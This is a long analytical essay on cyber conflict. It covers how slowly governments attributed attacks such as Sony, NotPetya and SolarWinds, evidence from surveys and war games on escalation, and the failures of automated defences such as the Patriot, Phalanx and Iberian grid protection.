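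Rid and Buchanan wanted governments to publish more evidence so that outsiders could check it and defend their own networks. Many governments still publish little. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a German study of government accusations, found that only some accusations mentioned evidence or a level of confidence. After the FBI accused North Korea of the Sony attack, several outside experts doubted the claim, partly because the bureau had withheld much of what it knew. The study also found that states increasingly coordinate their accusations. Coordination makes an accusation harder to dismiss, but it probably also delays it, since every government involved has to agree on the wording.

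Political pressure can build before investigators finish their work. In autumn 2026, hackers attacked refrigeration units in European supermarkets and spoiled millions of euros' worth of frozen food. On 5 November, The Moscow Times reported that the Kremlin had dismissed growing speculation about Russian involvement (*Moscow Denies It's Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets*, 2026). Rid and Buchanan warned that in a serious crisis, politics could move faster than the investigation, and that rushing attribution would make it worse.

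### How long governments took

The table shows days from the attack or, for the two spying cases, from the day the public learned of the intrusion. The dates of attribution and response come from the governments' announcements.

| Case | Start of count | Public attribution | First public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014, by the FBI (25 days) | 2 January 2015, US sanctions (39 days) |
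| Democratic National Committee | 14 June 2016 | 7 October 2016, by US intelligence and Homeland Security (115 days) | 29 December 2016, US sanctions and expulsions (198 days) |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, by Britain and the US (233 days) | 15 March 2018, US sanctions (261 days) |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 5 January 2021, "likely" Russian (23 days); 15 April 2021, Russia's foreign intelligence service (123 days) | 15 April 2021, US sanctions and expulsions (123 days) |
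| Polish power grid | 29 December 2025 | 13 July 2026, by Britain and the EU (196 days) | The same day, joint condemnation (196 days) |

In the Polish case, hackers tried to cut communication between renewable energy equipment and power distributors. According to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026), they also tried to use a data-wiping program but caused no widespread disruption. Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The EU's *Cyber / Russia* statement accused the same unit of controlling several hacking groups, and the Polish government welcomed the joint condemnation in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026).

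The dates of formal attributions can make governments look slower than they were. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within four days, and Poland's prime minister pointed to groups linked to Russian intelligence in January 2026, about six months before the joint statement. The Washington Post reported that the CIA had attributed NotPetya to Russian military intelligence by November 2017, three months before the US government did so publicly.

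Secret responses may also have come sooner. North Korea lost its internet connection on 22 December 2014, four weeks after the Sony attack. The United States never publicly accepted responsibility, and the White House described the January sanctions as the first part of its response. Libicki had noted that secret retaliation might let the attacker's leaders drop the matter, because they would face no public pressure to hit back. He also warned that an agency that doesn't have to defend its evidence in public may act on weaker evidence.

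The table leaves out every attack that governments never publicly answered. In *Avoiding Escalation in Cyberspace*, the political scientists Valeriano and Maness found that 78% of the cyber actions they had recorded drew no counterstrike, either in cyberspace or by conventional means. Their data can't capture secret replies, and a government that does nothing may be indifferent or helpless rather than patient. Still, if delay were as dangerous as officials feared in 2012, doing nothing would have been worse, and it is hard to find countries that suffered serious harm as a result.

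Some penalties arrive so late that they can't have been urgent. Arab News' *UK sanctions senior Russian GRU officers over cyberattacks* reported that Britain had cited the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee when it announced sanctions in 2025. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, described sanctions that the United States imposed in August 2026 on Iranian hackers who had been active since 2023. The Treasury announced them as part of a wider effort to pressure Iran while Washington tried to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Their timing apparently depended more on that crisis than on the progress of the investigation.

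### Knowing and still waiting

Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party's national organisation. WikiLeaks published thousands of them on 22 July 2016, during the presidential campaign. According to the Washington Post, the CIA told President Obama in early August that Vladimir Putin was personally directing the operation. The US government waited another two months to accuse Russia publicly.

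The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that officials had worried about appearing to help one candidate and about undermining confidence in the election by warning of interference. They had also wanted a firmer attribution. In the meantime, CIA director John Brennan privately warned the head of the FSB on 4 August, and Obama privately warned Putin in person on 5 September.

This case fits Libicki's argument least well. The election was on 8 November, 147 days after the intrusion became public. The formal accusation came 32 days before the vote, but the sanctions came 51 days after it. On the day of the accusation, WikiLeaks began publishing another set of stolen emails, from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Leaders had months to decide, but the election set a deadline, and they arguably responded too late. Nobody knows whether earlier sanctions would have stopped the leaks,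 and Obama's advisers feared that sanctions might provoke something worse, such as tampering with voter records.

The responses were mostly the kind Libicki had recommended. RAND's *U.S. Must Focus on Protecting Critical Computer Networks from Cyber Attack* (2009) summarised his advice as trying diplomatic, economic and legal measures first. Sanctions and indictments also have the advantage that a government can withdraw them if it turns out to be wrong.

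### Restoring service is the urgent part

Defenders have to keep the damage from spreading while leaders debate penalties. In the SolarWinds case, Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates to a widely used program for managing networks. On the day the intrusion became public, the US cybersecurity agency told federal departments to disconnect the affected software immediately and report back by noon the next day. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia four months later.

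People can make even costly emergency decisions quickly. Shortly before 5 am on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a computer. Criminals had encrypted part of the company's office network, and staff didn't know whether the criminals could also reach the pipeline's controls. A supervisor ordered a shutdown, and by 6:10 am staff had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline, according to the chief executive's testimony to the Senate.

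The shutdown took about 70 minutes. The FBI named the criminal group, DarkSide, on 10 May. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on 12 May, five days after the attack, by which time drivers in several states had emptied petrol stations. The first public penalty came on 7 June, 31 days after the attack, when the Justice Department announced that it had recovered much of the ransom.

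The shutdown is weak evidence against the idea that only software can act in time. The hackers don't appear to have reached the controls, so we don't know whether 70 minutes would have been fast enough to stop an attack on them. The shutdown also did most of the visible harm, as it did in the NHS trusts that disconnected during WannaCry. A program could have closed the valves in seconds, but it would have had no better information than the supervisor about whether that was necessary.

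### When waiting could be costly

Libicki's argument fails if the attack threatens the means of retaliation. He advised attackers to leave nuclear command systems alone, because a nervous government might conclude that it had to use its weapons or lose them. It could reach that conclusion with its missiles intact if it feared that its orders might soon stop getting through.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution tested how people behave in that position. Over three years from 2017, she and her colleagues ran a war game with 580 players, including former heads of state and military officers. They gave some teams a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system, and those teams overwhelmingly used it. The players seemed to think that a secret, deniable operation carried little risk, and that they had to act before the other side fixed the flaw that made the hack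 possible.

Teams that learned their own nuclear command was vulnerable often authorized junior commanders in advance to launch. Some relied on automation or AI to launch on warning of an attack. So once players doubted they could retaliate later, they gave up the human control that presidents have mostly kept over cyber retaliation. A game between imaginary countries is weak evidence of what real leaders would do, and most players never used nuclear weapons. But Eisenhower's delegation of launch authority suggests that fear of losing the ability to retaliate can influence real presidents too. Schneider also noted that Washington and Moscow had never agreed to leave each other's nuclear command systems alone.

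Waiting could also be dangerous if hackers disable a military system just before an assault. An attacker might knock out an air-defence battery long enough for bombers to get through, even if technicians could repair it the same afternoon. Suppose the radar fails when the aircraft are 12 minutes away. If the crew needs 5 minutes to rule out an ordinary fault and 4 minutes to get fighters into the air, that leaves 3 minutes to decide.

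When a radar fails, a commander must urgently decide whether to launch fighters, but not whom to punish. This is close to what officials predicted, except that the commander doesn't need to know who hacked the radar, and can recall the fighters if it was a fault. Libicki put the military's priorities in the same order: find out whether a physical attack is coming, make the damage look small, restore the systems, and only then think about retaliation. When Russian hackers disabled Viasat equipment as the invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, Western governments took 75 days to blame Russia formally, but Ukraine had been fighting back since the first morning.

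A country often has some warning too. Libicki cited the political scientist Richard Betts, who found that the major surprise attacks of the twentieth century all came during long periods of tension. In such a period, a military can spend days or weeks patching its systems and checking for intruders.

Tension is less helpful when a nuclear warning system fails. A commander can recall fighters but not missiles, and a government already expecting war is more likely to mistake a fault for the start of one. Schneider therefore recommends making nuclear command systems more resilient, so that leaders who lose part of the network are still confident they could retaliate later.

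## Why cyber exchanges did not spiral into war

A cyber exchange can spiral only if both sides keep responding to each other, so a government that waits months to respond, or never does, interrupts the escalation. The prediction could still have come true if a few attacks had set off increasingly severe replies, but no state has publicly answered another state's cyber attack with armed force. It is less clear whether exchanges stayed small because speed did no harm or because the two sides had little reason to fight.

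Escalation can mean that hackers do increasing damage to each other's networks, or that a government moves from hacking to bombs and missiles. In *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, Healey and Singh (2025) argue that conflict within cyberspace has intensified constantly but has not yet spread outside it. They borrow two measures from control theory, the engineering study of feedback. *Gain* is the size of a response relative to the provocation. *Lag* is the time between the provocation and the response.

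Whether a cyber exchange grows depends on its gain, which is the harm each reply does relative to the attack before it. If the first attack does 100 points of harm and the gain is 80%, the tenth reply does about 11 points. If the gain is 120%, the tenth reply does about 619. The lag between moves determines how long leaders have to stop the exchange. With a lag of 60 days, they have 600 days before the tenth reply, but if software replies within a minute, they have at most ten minutes. When an exchange dies out because its gain is low, nobody learns from it how dangerous a short lag would have been.

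### Why cyber attacks are poor tools for escalation

In a 2019 article, Borghard and Lonergan, who had expected the 2018 delegation to cause little escalation, attributed the limited escalation in cyber exchanges to the nature of the weapons. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) summarises their argument, which is easiest to follow from the position of a president who wants to hit back harder after a clash.

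A president who wants to launch a cyberattack may find that none is ready, because hackers haven't yet broken into a suitable target. If one is ready, nobody can be sure how much damage it will do, and the damage will often be small or temporary. Using it also shows the victim which flaw to repair, so the same attack may not work the next day. The victim's leaders have few military responses that seem to fit a six-hour blackout.

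This buffer against escalation depends on cyber weapons being slow to prepare and unreliable, so it would weaken if AI made them quicker to build and more predictable.

Leaders can also use a cyber operation instead of a more violent attack, which Healey and Jervis call "pressure release". In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people. He allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. Trump might have cancelled the strikes even without a cyber option. The relief was also temporary, because the following January the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

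### What the incident data show

In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen analysed 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber reply within a year. Of those replies, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and 25 of the other 35 were American counter-operations against repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. Replies tended to match the original attack in severity. None scored above 6 on a scale where 7 to 10 mean sustained national damage and deaths.

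Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that countless operations never become public. If there were one secret reply for every known one, each to a different operation, 178 of the 272 operations (65%) would have drawn a reply, reversing the finding that most attacks go unanswered. But governments can't hide a war, so secrecy weakens the finding that cyber attacks haven't started one much less.

A bigger problem for that finding is that only about 15% of the operations, or roughly 40, aimed to degrade or destroy something. If each had carried an independent 7% risk of starting a war, there would still have been a 5% chance of no war, because 0.93⁴⁰ is about 0.05. The data therefore make a high risk per attack unlikely but can't rule out a risk of a few per cent, which would be alarming over several decades.

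These counts are also little help in judging how quickly states replied. Any reply within a year counts, so one that took an hour is treated the same as one that took eleven months. Rival states also hack each other all the time, so some operations counted as replies may have been under way before the attack they supposedly answered.

Valeriano and Jensen warned that the more aggressive American policy of 2018 could end the calm by leading rivals to treat every intrusion, including ordinary spying, as preparation for an attack.

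### What people choose in surveys

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force if the damage came from hacking. Kreps and Schneider called this a firebreak, a line that people see between cyber operations and armed conflict. According to a summary in Good Authority, respondents were reluctant to use force even after a cyber attack that killed thousands.

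In another experiment, Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans supported answering a cyber attack in kind but became more willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage rose. Both results can be true, because the firebreak may lower support for war at every level of damage and still fail to prevent one after a catastrophe. The firebreak may also fade. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of support for retaliation, calls the cause of the difference unclear, since people respond to cyber and conventional terrorism in similar ways.

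Jensen and Valeriano ran a larger experiment in the United States, Russia and Israel, reported in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019). They asked roughly 1,000 adults in each country to advise an imaginary state, Green, in a crisis with its rival, Purple. Both states had nuclear weapons, disputed the same territory and had been through several recent crises, all of which should have made escalation more likely. Jensen and Valeriano varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether Green could respond with cyber operations.

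| Country | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Escalation was the least popular choice in every country, and cyber incidents did not make it noticeably more popular. The results gave some support to the idea that cyber operations replace riskier ones. When Americans had no cyber options, 110 of them recommended a show of military force, compared with 66 when they did. Part of that drop may reflect the longer list of options. Russians who had cyber options and chose to escalate picked an attack on the rival's nuclear command systems more often than any other option, but their answers were spread fairly evenly and the preference was not statistically significant.

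These surveys are useful evidence about public pressure. A president whose voters aren't demanding revenge can wait for better attribution. The surveys are much weaker evidence about what a president would do with twenty minutes to decide, because the respondents had no such deadline and no responsibility for the result. Jensen and Valeriano also asked for only one response, which Purple never answered, so their experiment could detect a willingness to escalate but couldn't show whether a spiral would follow.

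### What officials did in war games

War games come closer to real decisions. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders as players. The adversary and the intensity of the crisis varied from game to game, and players could use any instrument of national power.

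In five of the six war games, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to use cyber weapons, and repeatedly said that cyber attacks could "lead to nuclear war". They were just as reluctant to retaliate against cyber attacks. The American teams did not respond to them in any of the games, even when an attack on allied countries did as much damage as a nuclear weapon. One player explained, "This is cyber, it's different psychologically."

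The organisers told players who had attacked them, so slow attribution can't explain this restraint. American military superiority might, since a country that expects to win anyway can absorb an attack. The result may therefore not apply to weaker states. In the sixth game, a bold American team leader reversed the usual pattern by using cyber attacks early against domestic and military targets and then launching a large conventional offensive.

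Borghard and Lonergan expected restraint because cyber weapons are weak, but the players held back because they thought the weapons were dangerous. In the 2019 crisis with Iran, Trump used a cyber operation because it seemed mild. If officials conclude from such cases that cyber attacks are safe, they may lose the fear that restrained the players.

### Cyber attacks during wars

Derek Ray, a US Air Force officer who has planned cyber operations, compared three recent wars for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. Russia launched significant cyber attacks about a month before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and again in the final 24 hours. Hamas began its cyber attacks twelve minutes after its assault on Israel on 7 October 2023. Israel seems to have waited nearly a week after it began bombing Iran in June 2025 before launching any major cyber attack. A pro-Israeli group then claimed to have hit an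 Iranian bank and a cryptocurrency exchange.

Ray found that cyber attacks had not led to escalation in any of these wars, but that physical attacks had, at least briefly. Examples include Israel's air strikes in Lebanon and the attacks on the Kerch bridge between Russia and Crimea. Victims of cyber attacks rarely named the hackers in public. The 2026 war with Iran fits the pattern, as cyber operations again played a minor part.

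The comparison is a weak test of escalation between the main combatants, because a cyber attack can hardly push two countries into armed conflict when they are already bombing each other. It is a better test of whether a war spreads. Russia's attack on Viasat also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member, and no NATO government answered with force. They held back at a very tense moment, although the damage in Germany was slight. Ray concludes from the general lack of consequences that countries outside a war may feel free to join in with cyber attacks.

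Israel's bombing of a building in Gaza in May 2019 is the main publicly known case of an armed response to hacking. Israel said that Hamas hackers worked there and that it bombed the building because they had attempted a cyber attack, so it did not treat the line between cyber and armed conflict as absolute.

The strike is a poor example of a spiral, however. Hamas is not a state, and Healey and Jervis note that the building was empty because Israel had given a warning. The two sides were already fighting, with militants in Gaza firing hundreds of rockets at Israel that weekend. The Israeli military also said it had stopped the cyber attack before it bombed the building, so it was not racing to prevent damage. The strike is good evidence that an army will bomb hackers once a war has begun, but we can learn little from it about whether hacking would start a war.

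### How a crisis could reverse the pattern

Healey and Jervis accept most of the evidence for restraint but think it describes fairly peaceful times. They think this pattern could change in several ways. Cyber attacks could become reckless enough to cause a crisis themselves. In a crisis with other causes, leaders could stop caring about risks that had previously deterred them. And when war seems close, some of the features that make cyber operations calming in peacetime could encourage a first strike, a change Healey and Jervis call the "escalation inversion".

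A cyber weapon can stop working before it is used, which gives a country a reason to use it early. Suppose a country has secret access to an enemy radar network that would be worth 100 points in a war, and each week there is a 30% chance that the enemy closes it. The chance that the access still works after four weeks is about 24% (0.7⁴), so a country that waits that long loses 76 points on average if war comes. If the chance of war is only 1%, the expected loss from waiting is less than one point, and nobody would risk a crisis to avoid it. The expected loss rises to about 61 points if the chance of war is 80%, and leaders are then also less afraid of provoking a war because they think it is coming anyway.

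Because the attack would kill few people and could be reversed, leaders may also convince themselves that the other side will tolerate it. Healey and Jervis therefore find Kreps and Schneider's survey less reassuring than most people do, because an enemy has more reason to try a cyber attack if Americans wouldn't take it very seriously. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to begin a military conflict with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous".

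The strategist Lawrence Freedman doubts that such an attack would achieve much. Hackers can't occupy territory, and the victim would probably respond, perhaps with conventional forces, even while trying to restore power. That is a good reason not to strike first, but Healey and Jervis need only assume that leaders believe striking first would give them an advantage. A leader who wrongly believed this could still start the same war.

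The war game on nuclear command systems that Schneider began in 2017 supports them on this point. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes how 115 teams each acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Each team had a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, a known vulnerability in its own, both, or neither. In the first scenario the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons.

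Of the teams that could hack the neighbour and had no vulnerability of their own, 45% hacked it in the first scenario and 82% in the second. Many combined the hack with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces by conventional means. Only teams that could hack the neighbour used nuclear weapons, and only in the second scenario. They were 21% of those without a vulnerability and 11% of those with one, which together represent only about ten teams.

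Fear of being hacked mostly discouraged escalation. In wargames, players whose own command system was vulnerable often said this made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons, although some teams also delegated launch authority. Confident players who thought they had an advantage were more dangerous.

These players were much bolder than the officials at the Naval War College, perhaps partly because the later games included students and people from industry as well as officials. The weapon probably mattered too. The designers deliberately made it better than most real ones, and told players that it had a "high probability of success" and could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. That removed much of the uncertainty on which Borghard and Lonergan's argument depends. The games are decent evidence that a reliable cyber weapon would tempt leaders in a severe crisis, but they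 can't show how fast the two sides would then escalate because, as in the surveys, no opponent replied to the players' moves.

### Harmless speed or low stakes

A cyber attack can do damage very quickly without forcing a quick reply. NotPetya crippled Maersk in seven minutes, but the governments that blamed Russia took months to respond, and their response did not provoke a larger conflict.

A runaway exchange would require replies that are fast as well as escalatory, and there is no public case of two states letting software retaliate against each other automatically. In the exchanges that outsiders can trace, people had to identify an attacker and choose a response. Their restraint is evidence that people can avoid escalating when they have time to think, but it can't show that automated systems would do the same.

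The stakes have been limited too. The introduction to *Cyberspace and Instability* (Chesney, Shires and Smeets, 2023) describes an academic consensus that most cyber operations stay below the threshold of armed conflict. Healey and Singh point out that the major cyber powers have generally avoided fighting each other by any means since the Cold War, so their restraint in cyberspace may result from that wider peace. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) found no examples of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. India and Pakistan fought briefly in May 2025, and hackers on both sides claimed successes, but no public evidence shows that these influenced either government.

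Low stakes probably explain more of the calm than the idea that speed is harmless. The same hypothetical weapon was almost twice as popular when the crisis was worse, and Leal and Musgrave's respondents grew more willing to escalate as casualties rose. But low stakes can't explain everything, because the officials at the Naval War College held back even after devastating attacks. The safest conclusion is that cyber attacks on the present scale seldom lead to war when people control the response. We know much less about what would follow an attack that killed thousands, and almost nothing about what would happen if software chose the response.

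### Escalation without speed

The evidence for slow escalation is stronger. Healey and Jervis measure it partly by the size of the forces involved. The central American military force for cyber conflict grew from about 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and dozens of countries created their own. Some of that growth reflects the spread of computers, but Healey and Jervis argue that governments also took greater risks with familiar methods. In 2008, foreign hackers stole documents from both American presidential campaigns and kept them for intelligence, whereas in 2016 Russia arranged for stolen emails to be published.

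In some cases, one cyber operation seems to have encouraged another. Iran's hackers concentrated on dissidents until Stuxnet, after which the country quickly built up its ability to attack foreign targets. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records earlier that year. American hackers then disrupted the Internet Research Agency in 2018. None of these governments had only minutes to decide. Putin had time to investigate the leak and apparently still blamed Washington for it.

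More time can leave a false belief uncorrected or even create one. Healey and Singh warn that when retaliation comes after a long delay, the victim may not connect it with anything its own side did and may see it as unprovoked. Secrecy makes this more likely. About 1.2 million people in the American government hold top-secret clearances, but Healey and Jervis estimate that only a few dozen know everything the United States and a particular adversary are doing to each other. An official outside that group could have months to choose a response and still not know which side had struck first.

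## Physical systems that already act faster than people can decide

Automatic systems on warships, in power grids and at stock exchanges have acted without human approval for decades, although no state is publicly known to have let software choose its response to a cyber attack. These systems are automatic because a missile, an electrical fault or a collapsing market can do serious harm before a person understands what is happening. Investigators have publicly examined several failures of these systems, usually in more detail than governments release about cyber operations.

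### How many seconds a person has

A warship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the waves until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 83 seconds later. At 800 metres per second, it takes 31 seconds. A small drone is much slower, but the defenders may not notice it until it is a kilometre away.

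The decision window is the time left after subtracting the time needed to confirm what the object is and the time needed to aim, fire and hit it. All the inputs here are illustrative.

| Threat | First seen at | Arrives in | Confirm what it is | Aim, fire and hit | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s | 25 km | 83 s | 10 s | 20 s | 53 s |
| Missile at 800 m/s | 25 km | 31 s | 10 s | 20 s | 1 s |
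| Drone at 40 m/s | 1 km | 25 s | 5 s | 10 s | 10 s |

Nobody can weigh evidence in one second. Earlier detection helps a great deal, because confirming and firing take the same 30 seconds however far away the missile is. If an aircraft overhead spotted the faster missile at 50 kilometres, the window would grow from one second to more than 30. But attackers can shorten the window again by firing several missiles at once. If four of the slower missiles arrived together and one officer had to judge each in turn, the officer would have about 13 seconds for each instead of 53.

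A ship has to stop an incoming missile before it hits, but its government can still take days to decide whether to retaliate.

### Approving the shot in advance

Navies deal with attacks that leave only a second to decide by making the decision earlier. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that fires at least 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles in the last mile or so of their flight. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for targets, tracks them and fires without further orders. In January 2024, CNN reported that the destroyer Gravely had used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile about a mile away. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers that distance in just over five seconds.

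Crews pre-authorise such weapons by setting limits before an attack. They choose a mode, which determines whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless somebody stops it. Target criteria might include a minimum speed and a course towards the ship. Geographic limits rule out directions or areas, such as a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. An operator can also veto a shot if there is time to recognise a mistake and act on it.

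When people have only a few seconds to veto a shot, the veto adds little protection, so safety depends mostly on the limits they set beforehand. During a Pacific exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both fliers ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range.

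The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles at much longer range, offers a similar choice of modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon under current US policy. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thought the automatic mode was too close to all or nothing because it gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

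### The Patriot deaths of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. Programmers had based the target criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and the criteria were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered a coded radio query from the battery, had a fault the aircrew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler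 query that might also have identified the jet. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only limited information about the airspace.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found no negligence because the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. That is compatible with the British findings, since most of the mistakes were made before the crew had to decide.

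Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before firing. This safeguard failed on 2 April, when electromagnetic interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on radar. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and the first launcher to become ready fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

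Patriot also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. A system that misidentified only one friendly flight in 20,500 as a missile would produce two false targets alongside the nine real ones, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18%, would be against its own side. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported the same share for Patriot in 2003 and called it unacceptable.

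An error rate that low would have mattered little in the war that engineers had designed the automatic mode for. They had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Very few friendly aircraft would have been up there to hit, whereas nearly everything in the sky over Iraq and Kuwait was friendly. A government facing nuclear destruction would also have accepted more risk.

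The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had already recommended running Patriot manually. Hawley agreed that crews had trusted the software too much, but he doubted that putting a person at the console would solve the problem. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require human control.

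Hawley had already warned the Army about this in a paper he drafted in 1992. He also accepted that a crew facing many missiles at once needs the automatic mode, and that operators who trust it too little can be overwhelmed.

### A human decision that failed

Fifteen years before the Patriot incidents, an American crew made a worse mistake with a person approving the shot. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military jets used. Sailors in the ship's control room misidentified it as an F-14 fighter, and it didn't answer their radio warnings. The captain approved the launch, and the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

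The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time, crew members told him the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Data recorded by Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system, showed it climbing, as an airliner would. Fogarty concluded that the equipment had worked and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to misread the data.

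The case is strong evidence that human approval can fail when there is little time to decide, but it doesn't show that a machine would have done better. An automatic rule that fired only on descending aircraft would not have fired on the airliner, but one that treated any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas as hostile would have shot it down sooner.

The captain also had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had fired two missiles at another American ship in the Gulf, the frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire.

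### Relays and the Iberian blackout

Power engineers long ago stopped relying on human approval to disconnect a faulty line. When a tree touches a transmission line, the current surges and can wreck equipment or destabilise the grid. A protective relay detects the change and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of*, an encyclopedia entry by the engineer Stanley Horowitz, classes a relay as high-speed if it operates within 50 milliseconds. The breaker takes nearly 40 milliseconds more, according to a 2022 conference summary from the IET, a British engineering institution. Suppose the fault would destabilise the grid in 150 milliseconds and the relay needs 10 to recognise it. That leaves 150 − 10 − 40 = 100 milliseconds for human approval, half the time a person needs to press a button.

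A relay can fail by missing a real fault or by disconnecting a healthy line. The surge from a fault distorts the relay's measurements, so a relay that acts faster is more likely to be wrong, and engineers sometimes add a delay. They also limit each relay to a zone so that it disconnects as little as possible. Most faults on transmission lines are temporary, so automatic equipment then reconnects the line, typically within about half a second, and customers may hardly notice if the relay was wrong.

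On 28 April 2025, protective equipment of this kind helped to black out Spain and Portugal. Enlit reported that a Spanish government committee had ruled out a cyber attack. The trouble was high voltage. Power stations can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, but they disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high. Each station that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage up further and caused others to disconnect.

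Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a timeline of the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Voltages began rising at many points on the grid at 12:32:00. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and within two more seconds it lost another 928 megawatts across several regions. By 12:33:19 the two countries' grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe's.

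Spain's operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. But they had to connect them by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the European association of grid operators, reported that about 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32 and that there was no time to add the rest. If connecting a reactor took two minutes, the window would have been 79 − 0 − 120 = −41 seconds, even for an operator who understood the problem at once. (The two minutes are illustrative.)

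Protection systems at some power stations disconnected them too soon, either at a lower voltage than the rules allowed or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The emergency schemes in both countries worked as designed but didn't help, because engineers had built them mainly for a shortage of generation. They cut off customers to reduce demand, which EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) noted can make high voltage worse.

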